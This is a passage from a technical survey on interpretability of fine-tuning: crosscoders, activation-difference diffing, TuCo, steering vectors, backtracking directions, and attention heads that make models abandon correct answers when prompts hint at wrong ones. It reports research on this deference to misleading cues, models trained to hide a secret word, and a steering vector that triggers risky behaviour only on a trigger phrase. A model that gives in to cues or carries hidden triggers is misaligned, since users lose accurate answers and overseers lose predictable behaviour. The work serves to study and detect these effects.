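| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
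| SHIFT, then retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Ablating 55 neurons chosen with balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Training on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Shi and colleagues report that ablating 55 random latents left worst-group accuracy at 24.4%, so the improvement depended on which latents were removed. The comparison with neurons is less fair because Marks and colleagues replaced the neurons with their averages but set the latents to zero.

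In Gemma-2-2B, SHIFT raised worst-group accuracy from 18.2% to 50.0%, and retraining afterwards raised it to 92.9%. A different method, which classified biographies by their similarity to 20 hand-chosen keywords, reached 86.7% without retraining. On Pythia-70M, that method reached 67.7%, less than SHIFT did.

The choice of dictionary also affects the results. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) repeated the Pythia-70M experiment and raised profession accuracy to 90% with a single TopK autoencoder, compared with 88% for standard autoencoders on the embedding and five layers. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) extended the test to Gemma-2-9B and got results similar to or better than SHIFT's with fewer latents and a faster search.

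These results all come from the same dataset of biographies. The annotator knew the task and could easily recognise gender as irrelevant, which would be harder with a subtle or unfamiliar bias. Marks and colleagues also didn't compare SHIFT with removing a single direction fitted to gender labels, which might have worked just as well. The experiment measured the effect of removing the 55 latents together, so it doesn't show that each one has a single function.

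### Six claims and the tests they need

Shi and colleagues distinguish six claims that researchers make about a feature. Each needs its own evidence:

| Claim | Test |
|---|---|
| 1. The activations contain information about the property. | A decoder predicts the property on new inputs better than a baseline that ignores the activations. |
| 2. A particular kind of decoder can read it accurately. | A decoder of that kind, such as a linear probe, reaches an accuracy fixed in advance. |
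| 3. The method has found the feature's true direction. | The estimate matches a known direction in artificial data. In a real model, agreement across seeds and widths gives only indirect support. |
| 4. The reconstruction can replace the original activations. | The model behaves the same with the reconstruction in place and the residual error left out. |
| 5. The feature affects behaviour in the proposed way. | Changing it changes the behaviour through the proposed pathway, and random changes of the same size don't. |
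| 6. The account explains the computation. | It correctly predicts the results of new interventions that played no part in building it. |

Passing a later test doesn't guarantee passing the earlier ones. SHIFT gives good evidence for claim 5 about a group of latents, but little for claim 3. A graph with error nodes can match the model's output exactly without supporting claim 4, because the error nodes restore whatever the latents leave out. Marks and colleagues found that removing the error nodes for the residual stream severely disrupted Pythia-70M, even though fewer than 100 nodes explained most of its performance at matching verbs to subjects.

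Claim 6 has the least support. *Circuits Updates* (2026), as Shi and colleagues describe it, tested whether a language model could pick out, from three to five similar latents, the one that would steer a given prompt. On a scale where 0 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is guessing, the model scored 0.457 using the latents' top examples. Adding the tokens the latents promote and their connections to later latents improved the score to 0.355. The connections helped, but the test covered only ten groups of latents, and most of the gap between guessing and a perfect ranking remained.

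## Finding what fine-tuning changed inside a model

Model diffing means comparing two checkpoints, usually one from before fine-tuning and one from after, to find out what changed inside the model. Researchers hope that this will be easier than explaining a whole model, because fine-tuning uses far less compute than pretraining and should change less. Four comparisons are common, listed here from the cheapest to the most expensive:

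| Comparison | What it requires | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight change | Only the two sets of weights | Which matrices changed, by how much and in how many directions | Which inputs the change affects, and how |
| Average activation difference | Running both models on ordinary text | What fine-tuning adds to the activations whatever the input | Changes that appear only on particular inputs |
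| Frozen dictionary | A sparse autoencoder trained on the earlier model | Which known latents became more or less active | Features for which the dictionary has no latent |
| Crosscoder | Training a new dictionary on both models | Candidates for features that only one model has | Whether a candidate is really new |

Looking only at the earlier checkpoint isn't enough. Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026) argue in *Beyond Static Interpretability* that a model doesn't yet have a mechanism for a task that is new to it, so the neurons that seem important for the task before fine-tuning can be very different from those that matter afterwards. All four comparisons are also descriptive, so showing that a difference causes new behaviour requires an intervention, such as swapping parts between checkpoints.

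### The size and rank of the weight change

Fine-tuning changes each weight matrix by ΔW = W_after − W_before. Researchers usually measure the size of this change by dividing the Frobenius norm of ΔW (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) by the Frobenius norm of W_before. To estimate its rank, they use singular value decomposition, which splits ΔW into rank-one matrices ordered by size, and count how many they need to rebuild most of ΔW. A low rank is informative only if training was free to change every weight, because a rank-8 adapter, for example, limits the rank of ΔW to at most 8.

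*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier studies in which fine-tuning changed models' weights only slightly, and in which adjusting relatively few numbers was enough to fine-tune a model.

But a small weight change can have a large effect. Suppose fine-tuning adds a rank-one change to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, with a norm 1% as large as the matrix's own. For an input vector in a random direction, the change alters the output by about 1% of its usual length. For an input exactly along the one direction the change responds to, it alters the output by about 64%, because the matrix's norm is spread over 4,096 directions while the change's norm is all in one. The size of ΔW therefore helps researchers decide where to look, but it is weak evidence about behaviour. It also doesn't reveal components whose input changed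 but whose weights stayed the same.

### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Subtracting the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's activations on the same text captures both kinds of change. Averaging this difference over many unrelated texts leaves what fine-tuning adds regardless of the input. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues, 2025) tests how much this average reveals about the training data.

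They examined 33 narrowly fine-tuned models, built from seven open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, for example about baking cakes. Six had trained on harmful advice about medicine, extreme sports or money, and six had learned a game in which they hide a secret word. The last had acquired a preference for cats from training on nothing but lists of numbers. The method had four steps:

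1. Run the model from before and after fine-tuning on 10,000 samples of pretraining text, and save the middle-layer activations at the first five tokens.
2. Subtract the earlier model's activations from the fine-tuned model's, and average the differences at each position.
3. Translate the average into words with Patchscope, which inserts a multiple of the vector into a prompt about repeating tokens and records which tokens the model predicts.
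4. Add a multiple of the average to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers 20 everyday prompts.

Between 20% and 80% of the top 20 tokens from Patchscope were relevant to the training data, depending on the model and the type of fine-tuning. For the model trained on numbers, these tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". Adding the average difference to this model's activations made it write about cats when asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist.

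In the main test, an agent based on GPT-5 tried to work out what each model had been fine-tuned for without seeing the training data. Depending on the condition, the agent received either the results of steps 3 and 4 or only the model's normal answers to the same 20 prompts. It could also send a limited number of further prompts to both versions of the model. Another language model, given the correct answer, graded the agent's answer from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 generally meant that the agent had found the broad topic, and higher grades required specific details.

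| Information given to the agent | Further prompts | Grade of at least 2 | Grade of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Normal answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The results depend on automated grading, but replacing the agent or the grader with other language models made little difference.

The researchers suspect overfitting. If every training example concerns cakes, a model can lower its loss by representing cakes all the time, even at the start of a text about something else. If so, removing this constant representation should raise the model's loss on its fine-tuning data and lower it on ordinary text. They tested this in three models trained on false facts by replacing the part of each activation that lies along the average difference with its value in the model before fine-tuning. Loss on the fine-tuning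 data rose in all three. Loss on ordinary text fell in the Qwen and Llama models but rose slightly in the Gemma model, where replacing activations along control directions was also disruptive.

Mixing ordinary text into the training data weakened the traces. Adding one ordinary sample for every ten fine-tuning samples reduced them substantially, and with equal amounts of each, no agent averaged a grade above 2. However, Llama 3.2 1B also learned the false facts less well.

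Researchers often test a diffing method by checking whether it finds a known change in a narrowly fine-tuned model. A method could pass this test just by detecting the constant trace. Ordinary chat training uses much more varied data, and the same tools found little or no trace of it. The narrow traces were also strong enough to stand out from the effects of chat training, since the agent did about as well when ten of the false-fact models were compared with their base models from before chat training. Success on narrowly fine-tuned models is therefore weak evidence that a method can explain what chat training changed.

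Fine-tuning may have changed a model a lot even if no trace appears. If the model learned to behave differently only after a rare phrase, the change would hardly affect an average over ordinary text.

### Measuring the contribution to one response

Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2025), in *TuCo*, measure how much fine-tuning contributes to the model's processing of a single prompt. At each layer l, they pass the fine-tuned model's residual stream x_l through both versions of the layer:

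P_l = f_before(x_l)

F_l = f_after(x_l) − f_before(x_l)

P_l is what the pretrained layer would have added to the stream, and F_l is the extra amount that the fine-tuned layer adds. The tuning contribution, or TuCo, compares their totals over all layers at the last token:

TuCo = ‖Σ F_l‖ / (‖Σ P_l‖ + ‖Σ F_l‖)

Here ‖·‖ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. TuCo is 0 if the fine-tuned layers add nothing extra, and it approaches 1 as their extra output grows relative to the rest.

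This definition assigns some effects of fine-tuning to pretraining. Suppose fine-tuning changes only the first layer, and that layer's new output activates a neuron in the unchanged tenth layer. The neuron's output counts towards P_l, even though it would have been zero without fine-tuning. Contributions from different layers can also cancel in the sum, so a low TuCo doesn't mean that fine-tuning had little effect.

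To test whether F_l affects behaviour, Nuti and colleagues multiplied it by a factor between 0.75 and 1.25 in every layer. They used 23 sets of yes-or-no questions about personality and opinions, choosing the factor on some questions and testing it on the others. Across nine models, the factor chosen to maximise agreement raised it by an average of 1.6 to 5.2 percentage points, depending on the model, and the factor chosen to minimise agreement lowered it by 2.8 to 25.2 points. These results show that changing the size of F_l changes behaviour, but not that TuCo ranks individual responses correctly.

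TuCo tended to be higher for chats, which resemble fine-tuning data, than for passages of web text. The probability that a randomly chosen chat had a higher TuCo than a randomly chosen passage (the AUC) was between 0.89 and 1.00 in eight models and 0.63 in the ninth. Prompts designed to get around safety training generally lowered TuCo.

Comparing only the final activations of the pretrained and fine-tuned models can give a different result from TuCo, which measures how much the fine-tuned layers contribute. Nuti and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B prompts with several examples of refusals, followed by a harmless question. As they added examples, the two models' final activations became more similar, but TuCo rose. TuCo measures only the amount of the layers' contribution, so finding out what they were doing requires other tools.

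### Applying a frozen dictionary to both models

A sparse autoencoder trained on the model before fine-tuning can represent the model's activations from before and after fine-tuning with the same latents. The autoencoder's weights stay frozen, so any change in the latents' values must come from the model's activations.

In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) used this method on Gemma 3 1B IT, which has 26 layers. The model was already instruction-tuned, so the study covers further fine-tuning, not the step from a base model to a chat model. Chopra fine-tuned separate copies on four tasks: deciding whether one sentence follows from another (MultiNLI), solving maths word problems (GSM8K), refusing harmful requests (WildJailbreak) and writing structured calls to software tools. The tool-calling task had 50 training examples, and the others had 2,000 each.

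Chopra then compared activations from before and after training at layers 7, 13 and 22, using existing dictionaries with about 16,000, 65,000 and 262,000 latents. The table gives the final cosine similarities for the activations, followed by those for the latents of the largest dictionary:

| Task | Layer 7 | Layer 13 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 0.996 / 0.874 | 0.992 / 0.830 | 0.960 / 0.557 |
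| GSM8K | 0.996 / 0.894 | 0.993 / 0.909 | 0.968 / 0.708 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.998 / 0.898 | 0.996 / 0.883 | 0.980 / 0.707 |
| Tool calling | 0.999 / 0.949 | 0.995 / 0.957 | 0.976 / 0.873 |

The activations hardly changed direction, but the active latents changed a lot, especially in layer 22. Chopra concludes that the activations look stable despite large changes in what they represent.

The contrast may be less dramatic than it looks. If two vectors of equal length have a cosine of 0.96, the difference between them is still 28% as long as either one. Each latent also has a threshold, so a modest shift in the activations can switch many latents on or off. Chopra didn't measure how much random shifts of the same size would change the latents, so it is unclear how much of the drop to 0.557 is specific to the task.

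Chopra split the activation differences into perpendicular directions, ordered by how much of the variation each explains. On the three tasks other than safety, the top direction explained 68–79% of the variation in layer 7 but only 17–33% in layer 22, so the change was more complex in the later layer. These figures describe the change in activations, and the change in weights could have a very different rank.

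Chopra then added each direction to 500 activations from before fine-tuning and recorded which latents switched on or off. For each direction that flipped unusually many latents, a language model sorted the ten latents that flipped most often into categories such as code, reasoning and safety.

Chopra concludes from these counts that safety training acts in earlier layers than the other tasks. Safety training had 30 flipped latents in layer 7 and 10 in layer 22, while the other tasks had at least as many in layer 22 as in layer 7. But the totals appear to be ten latents for each unusual direction, so the conclusion depends on finding three such directions in layer 7 and only one in layer 22. The similarities in the table suggest the opposite, since safety training also changed the latents most in layer 22.

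Chopra also reports that fine-tuning disturbed code-related latents on tasks unrelated to code. In layer 22, 4 of the 10 flipped latents for MultiNLI (40%) and 5 of the 20 for GSM8K (25%) were code-related. The study doesn't report what share of all latents in the layer are code-related, so these numbers could be close to chance.

Dictionary size also affected the categories. For tool calling, the share of flipped latents in layer 22 that seemed unrelated to any assistant skill fell from 42.5% with the smallest dictionary to 12% with the largest. Some apparent side effects of fine-tuning may therefore come from latents that mix several features.

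### Crosscoders and latents that only seem new

If fine-tuning creates a new feature, a dictionary trained on the earlier model probably has no latent for it. A crosscoder, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024, addresses this by training one dictionary on both models. Its encoder reads both activation vectors and computes a single set of latent activations z_i, and separate decoders rebuild each model's vector:

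ĥ_before = c_before + Σ z_i B_i

ĥ_after = c_after + Σ z_i A_i

Latent i has two directions, B_i for the earlier model and A_i for the later one. If only the later model uses the latent, B_i should be close to zero. Researchers express this as a relative norm:

½ × (1 + (‖A_i‖ − ‖B_i‖) / max(‖A_i‖, ‖B_i‖))

This value is 1 for a latent exclusive to the later model, 0 for one exclusive to the earlier model and 0.5 for one with equally long directions in both. *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and found three groups of latents: shared, base-only and chat-only. The chat-only latents may not all represent concepts that chat training created.

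Minder and colleagues trained crosscoders on the same pair of models and found that the standard training objective can create such latents by itself. The objective adds a sparsity penalty of λz_i(‖A_i‖ + ‖B_i‖) to the reconstruction loss. As in an ordinary sparse autoencoder, this penalty lowers each estimate by λ/2. With λ = 0.2, a feature with a value of 1 in the chat model and 0.08 in the base model gets estimates of 0.9 and 0. The latent then looks exclusive to the chat model, although the base model also has the feature, but more weakly. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage.

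A feature can also look exclusive to one model when it is equally strong in both. The crosscoder can represent it with one shared latent, or with a chat-only latent and a base-only latent. The total penalty is the same either way, so the objective does not favour the shared latent. Minder and colleagues call this latent decoupling. As this explanation predicts, they found pairs of chat-only and base-only latents with a cosine similarity of 1.

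The paper introduces latent scaling to identify false candidates. For each chat-only latent, the method finds the multiple of its contribution z_iA_i that best fits the base model's activations, and divides it by the multiple that best fits the chat model's. A ratio near 0 means the latent is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both. Fitting the latent separately to the base reconstruction and to the residual error shows which artefact occurred, because information lost through shrinkage appears in the error, while decoupled features appear in the reconstruction. Most of the 3,176 chat-only latents from the standard crosscoder failed the latent scaling test.

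Training with BatchTopK instead of the penalty largely removed both artefacts. BatchTopK doesn't push short directions to zero, and it discourages splitting a shared feature because the split uses two of the limited number of active latents instead of one. Most of the resulting chat-only latents passed the test.

Minder and colleagues also checked whether the relative norm identifies latents that affect behaviour. They added latents' chat-side contributions to the base model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how far the predictions were from the normal chat model's. They took the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest relative norms and split them into a more exclusive half and a less exclusive half. Near the start of a response, the more exclusive half closed 50% of the gap between the two models' predictions, and the less exclusive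 half closed 6%. With the standard crosscoder, the more exclusive half did no better than the other.

Many of the chat-only latents were easy to interpret. Some were active for harmful requests or false statements by the user, and one was much more active for "When were you scared?" than for "When are people scared?" About 40% were active mainly on the special tokens that separate turns in a conversation. But all the latents together closed only 59% of the gap over full responses, and the crosscoder's residual error contained at least as much of the difference between the models as the latents did.

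Shi and colleagues describe related work by Mishra-Sharma and colleagues (2025), who changed the penalty. Suppose A_i and B_i both have length 1. The standard penalty adds the lengths, so it is 2 for a shared latent, the same as for two exclusive latents. If the penalty instead uses the length of the single vector formed by concatenating A_i and B_i, it falls to √2, or about 1.41, for the shared latent, which favors sharing. No exclusive latents appeared with this penalty. This shows how strongly the objective affects the result, but it also means the new penalty might hide features that really are exclusive.

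Mishra-Sharma and colleagues also found that exclusive latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and that many were polysemantic. To find out whether this was a property of the models, they built a toy model in which they knew which features were shared. The gap in activity appeared when a crosscoder had 1,024 latents for 700 features, but not when it had 4,096 latents for 450. A small crosscoder can't represent every feature, and a shared latent reduces the error for both models, so an exclusive latent has to be active more often to reduce the total error as much. Giving a small set of shared latents a lower penalty reduced the gap. These results explain why exclusive latents are so active, but they don't show how many are falsely exclusive. Researchers can test that by comparing a crosscoder's exclusive latents with features known to be exclusive. The toy model in *Cross-Architecture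 Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) allows this comparison because it has 2,048 known concepts, some visible to only one of two artificial models.

*SAE on activation differences* trains a sparse autoencoder directly on the difference between two models' activations, which avoids dividing latents into shared and exclusive ones. Some of the autoencoder's latents captured specific changes in behaviour, although the paper describes the findings as preliminary.

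Even a crosscoder without these artefacts can't show that fine-tuning created a feature. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell a newly learned latent from an existing one that has become active on different inputs.

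## Testing whether fine-tuning reused existing mechanisms or built new ones

Researchers test whether fine-tuning reused the base model's existing mechanisms by moving parts between the base and fine-tuned checkpoints, or by replacing fine-tuning with a simpler change. They then check whether the new behaviour appears.

A claim of reuse should specify what the fine-tuned model reuses. A base model may represent "this approach isn't working" without having any components that act on it. Or it may have such components but connect them differently than the fine-tuned model does, or use them only in some kinds of text. Findings from the same fine-tuned model can therefore appear to support either reuse or new mechanisms, depending on which part a study examines.

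Early studies mostly supported reuse. Prakash and colleagues (2024) found that fine-tuning strengthened the base model's existing circuit for entity tracking, or keeping track of the objects in a text and their properties. Jain and colleagues (2024) found that fine-tuning can add a thin "wrapper" around an existing ability, and that removing the wrapper exposes the ability again. But Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, object that such studies often chose tasks that the models could already do. For example, GPT-2 gets about 98% of indirect object identification questions right without fine-tuning, so fine-tuning has little to add.

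### The causal tests

| Test | Result that suggests reuse | Result that suggests new machinery | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the task's circuit in both checkpoints | The same components and connections matter in both, and they do the same thing | Some matter only after training | Find the circuit twice in one checkpoint, using different examples |
| Copy the base model's weights for the suspected components into the fine-tuned model | The new behaviour survives | The new behaviour disappears | Copy random components, and also some weights known to affect the behaviour |
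| Copy activations or attention patterns from the fine-tuned model into the base model | The base model shows the new behaviour | The base model doesn't respond | Copy from random heads or layers |
| Add one fixed vector to the base model instead of training it | The base model shows the new behaviour | Only the fine-tuned model responds to the vector | Add a random vector of the same length, and check accuracy |

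These tests work because fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights, so a given head or direction usually has a similar role in both checkpoints. This wouldn't be true of two models trained separately.

Large models have too many connections to ablate one by one. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry* (2025) explains that a gradient-based estimate can score all of them with one forward and one backward pass. These estimates are noisy, so a difference between two checkpoints' circuits is evidence that fine-tuning changed the circuit only if it is larger than the difference between two searches in the same checkpoint.

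A head copied from the base model into the fine-tuned model still receives input from that model's other layers, so if the behaviour survives the copy, the change that produced it could be in those layers.

### When an adapter amounts to one constant vector

A low-rank adapter adds BAx to a layer's output, where x is the layer's input at one token. Write x as μ + d, where μ is the average input over many tokens and d is the difference between this token's input and the average:

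BAx = BAμ + BAd

BAμ is the same at every token. If BAd is small by comparison, one fixed steering vector could replace the adapter. The later layers are then the same as in the base model, so any mechanisms the new behaviour needs in those layers must have existed before fine-tuning.

*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found adapters for Gemma 3 12B that came close to this. Out-of-context reasoning means drawing conclusions from fine-tuning data that no single example states. In one task, the model learned distances and directions between "City 12345" and other cities, then had to name the city. In another, it learned to choose risky or safe options, then had to describe its own attitude to risk. In a third, it learned the outputs of an unnamed function, then had to describe the function.

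Researchers trained rank-64 adapters on the feed-forward part of a single layer. They compared the vectors that an adapter added at 20 tokens of a training example and at 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. An adapter of this rank can add vectors in 64 independent directions, but nearly all pairs of the compared vectors had a cosine close to 1 or −1, which means the vectors lay almost along a single line.

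The amount the adapter added could still vary from token to token, so Wang, Engels and colleagues also tested a fixed amount. They combined an adapter's output vectors into a single vector and added it to the base model. On the function task, this extracted vector worked in early layers, but less reliably than the adapter. Vectors trained from scratch did at least as well as adapters on the risk, city and function tasks. For cities and functions, however, they added the trained vector only at the codename's tokens, so the rule about where to add it also contributed to those results.

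These results cover only fine-tuning with one adapter, placed in the layer that worked best for each task. Adapters on all layers learned the city and function training tasks but almost completely failed the out-of-context tests, so the comparison shows little about what they had learned.

An obvious way to build a steering vector for a function that divides by four is to subtract the activation at the codename from the average activation at "divide_by_four". Steering with such a vector worked in early layers, but the trained vectors had low cosine similarity with it and with vectors from other training runs. Two vectors can therefore produce the same behaviour without being similar, so a low cosine similarity between a base model's vector and a fine-tuned model's vector doesn't rule out that fine-tuning reused an existing mechanism.

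A fixed vector can produce conditional behaviour. Wang, Engels and colleagues trained a vector to make the model take risks only when the prompt contained a trigger phrase. They added the vector at the last token of every prompt, with or without the trigger, and the model behaved as intended on nearly all new prompts of the same kind. They argue that the vector changes the last token's attention queries so that existing heads attend to the trigger whenever it is present. When they restored the original queries in all the layers they examined, the trigger stopped working. But neither the vector nor an adapter taught the model to report that it had a trigger, so this task gave no example of out-of-context reasoning.

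### Backtracking

Models trained to reason step by step often backtrack, which means that they abandon one line of thought and try another, typically after a word such as "Wait". Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, tested whether this depends on something the base model already had. They compared Llama-3.1-8B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model fine-tuned from it:

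1. Generate answers to 300 prompts with the reasoning model, and have GPT-4o label the sentences that backtrack.
2. Run both models on these same answers and save the residual stream at layer 10.
3. For each model, average the activations from about 13 to 8 tokens before backtracking starts, and subtract the average over the whole set of answers.
4. Add a multiple of each vector to each model while it writes, and measure what share of its words are "wait" or "hmm".

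The window in step 3 usually covers the start of the previous sentence, so the vector comes from activations that precede the word "Wait".

| Vector computed from | Added to the base model | Added to the reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| The base model | No backtracking | More backtracking |
| The reasoning model | No backtracking | More backtracking |

In the reasoning model, the two vectors were about equally effective. The direction therefore existed before the reasoning training, but it triggered backtracking only afterwards. This suggests that the training reused an existing representation and changed how later layers use it. Ward and colleagues didn't locate that change, so it could be a new circuit or a new connection to an old one.

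The base model may instead have failed to respond because it wasn't already reasoning step by step, and so had little to backtrack from. Giving it a few worked examples of such reasoning before adding the vector would help to show whether it lacks the mechanism for backtracking or just needs a suitable context.

The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, which Ward and colleagues take as a sign that they capture the same representation. At that similarity, one vector accounts for about 55% of the other's squared length. Random directions would share far less, but they are a weak comparison because both vectors come from the same sentences. The steering results are better evidence that the base model's direction matters.

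Ward and colleagues found that the base model's vector doesn't point towards the output directions for "wait" or "but", so it doesn't work just by making those words more likely. It also increased backtracking far more than vectors from other kinds of sentence, such as deductions and descriptions of the problem. But random noise also made the reasoning model write "Wait" more often while its text stayed coherent, so some of the effect may be a general reaction to disturbed activations.

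The direction is only part of the mechanism behind backtracking. It was present at a large share of tokens, and the reasoning model sometimes backtracked without it or failed to backtrack when it was present. Steering worked at moderate strengths but not at small ones, so Ward and colleagues suggested that several such directions act together.

The keyword count is also a rough measure of backtracking. GPT-4o classified 63% of the flagged sentences as backtracking when the model was not steered, and only 48% at the highest steering strength checked. Ward and colleagues themselves judged about 83% of flagged sentences to be real backtracking. They studied a single pair of models and describe the result as an existence proof.

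### Misleading cues

Language models sometimes abandon a correct answer when the prompt hints at a wrong one, such as "I think the answer is B". A common explanation is that alignment training teaches them to agree with users. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) tested this explanation by comparing models at successive stages of training. They used multiple-choice questions with four kinds of cue: a suggested answer, a fake earlier answer attributed to the model, an irrelevant fact about a wrong option, and an earlier example that gives the same question a wrong label.

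They first looked for the responsible heads in chat-tuned models. For questions where the cue had changed a correct answer to the cued wrong one, they replaced a head's last-token output with its output on the same question without the cue. They ranked the heads by how many answers this reversed, then patched the top eight together. In Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, patching the top eight reversed 69% to 92% of the switched answers, compared with at most 8% for random sets of eight. For Llama, they had also used a fifth of the test cases to select the heads. In Qwen-2.5-14B, patching the top eight reversed only 44%.

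The heads weren't specific to one kind of cue. In the two models tested for this, patching heads selected without one kind of cue still reversed 60% to 98% of the answers that kind had switched. The finding applies mainly to multiple-choice questions. When users stated wrong beliefs before open questions, patching the circuit reversed only 16% of switched answers in Gemma-2-2b and 7% in Llama, where patching one random set of heads reversed 5%.

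#### Did alignment build the heads?

Gupta and colleagues copied the base model's query and output weights for six of these heads into Tulu-3, a chat-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B. If alignment had taught these heads to follow cues, the copy should have made the model choose the cued wrong option less often. But the model chose it on 81–82% of cued prompts with the copied weights, compared with 80% without them. In Gemma-2-2b, the share fell from 100% to between 95% and 99%.

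To check that copying weights can change this behaviour, Gupta and colleagues copied the chat-tuned model's first twelve layers into the base model, which raised the share of cued wrong answers from 21% to 90%. This positive control involved far more weights than the six heads contain, so it doesn't show that copying only those heads' weights could have revealed a change. They conclude only that post-training doesn't build the circuit they identified, and allow that it may still change these heads.

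Base models had seemed resistant to cues largely because of the prompt format. Chat-tuned models normally read questions in a template that marks the user's and the assistant's turns, and four of the six base models rarely answered correctly in that format. A model that is wrong without a cue has no correct answer to give up. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B switched to the cued answer, counting only questions that both versions answered correctly without the cue:

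| Format | Questions | Base model | Chat-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat template | 40 | 0% | 47.5% |
| Plain text | 173 | 75.1% | 58.4% |

Alignment seems to cause switching if models are tested only in the chat template, but in plain text, tuning significantly reduced switching in four of six models. In OLMo-2-7B, tuning seemed to increase switching from 33% to 43%, but the increase was no longer significant when Gupta and colleagues scored the model's written answers instead of its logits.

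#### What activates the heads in chat format

Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama base model on about 200 general assistant examples that contained no cues. The model gave the cued wrong answer on 86% to 94% of prompts when tested in the chat template, compared with 80% for Tulu-3 after supervised fine-tuning on 939,000 examples. Patching the eight heads found earlier reversed 54% to 73% of the new switches to the cued answer, while patching random heads reversed at most 3%. Fine-tuning on 200 examples of code also raised the rate, to 81–91%. Learning to answer in the chat format seems to be enough to activate the heads, without any training on agreement.

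The most direct evidence that the heads could follow cues before fine-tuning comes from an experiment that left the base model's weights unchanged. Gupta and colleagues put eight ordinary dialogue turns before each question, which raised the base model's rate of cued wrong answers from 22% to 69%. Patching six heads, three that mostly attend to the cued letter and three that pass its effect on, undid 53% of the answer switches caused by the turns.

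The same text without chat roles had no such effect. On 41 questions that the model answered correctly with either version, the dialogue caused 19 switches and the plain version none. Another control was meant to test whether the role markers alone were enough, but it was inconclusive. When the dialogue contained a user's false statement and the assistant's reply to it, the base model almost never gave either the correct answer or the cued one.

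Gupta and colleagues also tried adding a single direction to the base model's activations instead of fine-tuning it. To get the direction, they averaged the difference between the fine-tuned and base models' activations at the last token in layer 12, using prompts without cues. On 120 prompts that hadn't contributed to the direction, the base model with the direction added gave the cued wrong answer 87% of the time, compared with 78% for the fine-tuned model and 18% for the base model with a random direction added.

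But without a cue, the shifted base model got only 40% of the questions right, compared with 79% for the fine-tuned model. The vector reproduced the susceptibility to cues but little of the ability to answer. The measure also counts every cued wrong answer, so part of the 87% may come from questions that the model would have got wrong without the cue. In addition, 45 of the 120 prompts shared a question with a prompt used to compute the direction.

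This experiment is also a reason to be cautious about Ward and colleagues' cosine of 0.74. A direction computed from general prompts had a cosine of about 0.70 with the direction that worked, but it raised the rate of cued wrong answers to only 28%.

#### What reinforcement learning changed

Gupta and colleagues compared each final Tulu-3 and OLMo-2 model with the checkpoint just before the last training stage, reinforcement learning. They measured how much a cue raised the probability of the cued wrong answer. The effect of the cue grew in 12 of 13 tests, by 1 to 12 percentage points, and 11 of these increases were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The effect didn't grow in the 70-billion-parameter Tulu model, but the last stage had changed that model's weights only 1/45 as much as those of the 8-billion-parameter version.

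To find what caused the increase, they ran each checkpoint with the other's attention patterns in six middle layers, leaving everything else unchanged. They measured the result as

M = (S_swapped − S_own) / (S_other − S_own)

where S is the size of the cue's effect. M is 0 if the swap does nothing and 1 if it brings a checkpoint fully to the other's level. For example, if the cue's effect is 0.30 before reinforcement learning and 0.36 after, a swap that raises the earlier checkpoint to 0.34 has an M of 0.67. With suggested answers, M was 0.72 and 0.73 for the two directions of the swap in Tulu-3-8B, and 0.61 and 0.62 in OLMo-2-7B. The swap didn't change any correct answers on questions without a cue.

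The planned control failed in Tulu. Gupta and colleagues had required in advance that the middle layers move the effect more than twice as much as any control set, with control sets excluding both these layers and the layers where heads attend to the cued letter. But two random sets that included layer 17, which holds an important head of the circuit, had an M of 0.63 to 0.74. When new controls also excluded layer 17, all 20 random sets for each model stayed below 0.3. This suggests that the effect is specific to the circuit's region, but not limited to the six chosen layers. The evidence is weaker than if the planned control had passed, because they noticed the role of layer 17 on the same questions.

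Another control failed when Gupta and colleagues extended the test to two new kinds of cue. Reinforcement learning had a measurable effect in three of the four cases, and M was 0.48 to 0.78 in those three. But M reached 0.47 for one random set in Tulu, above the limit of 0.3. Across the whole study, Gupta and colleagues list thirteen rules set in advance that the results didn't meet.

One of those rules concerned whether a constant vector could imitate this training stage. In each middle layer, the researchers added the average change in the last token's query. In Tulu, this moved the effect as much as swapping all the queries did, with M around 0.5. In OLMo, it moved the effect only 40% to 44% as much as the full swap. In Tulu, much of the change from reinforcement learning therefore resembles a fixed shift, while in OLMo more of it depends on the input.

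Increasing only the three identified heads' attention to the cue had no comparable effect in Tulu and moved OLMo less than halfway. The model reuses these heads, but changes in earlier layers affect how strongly it follows the cue.

### Evidence for reorganised circuits

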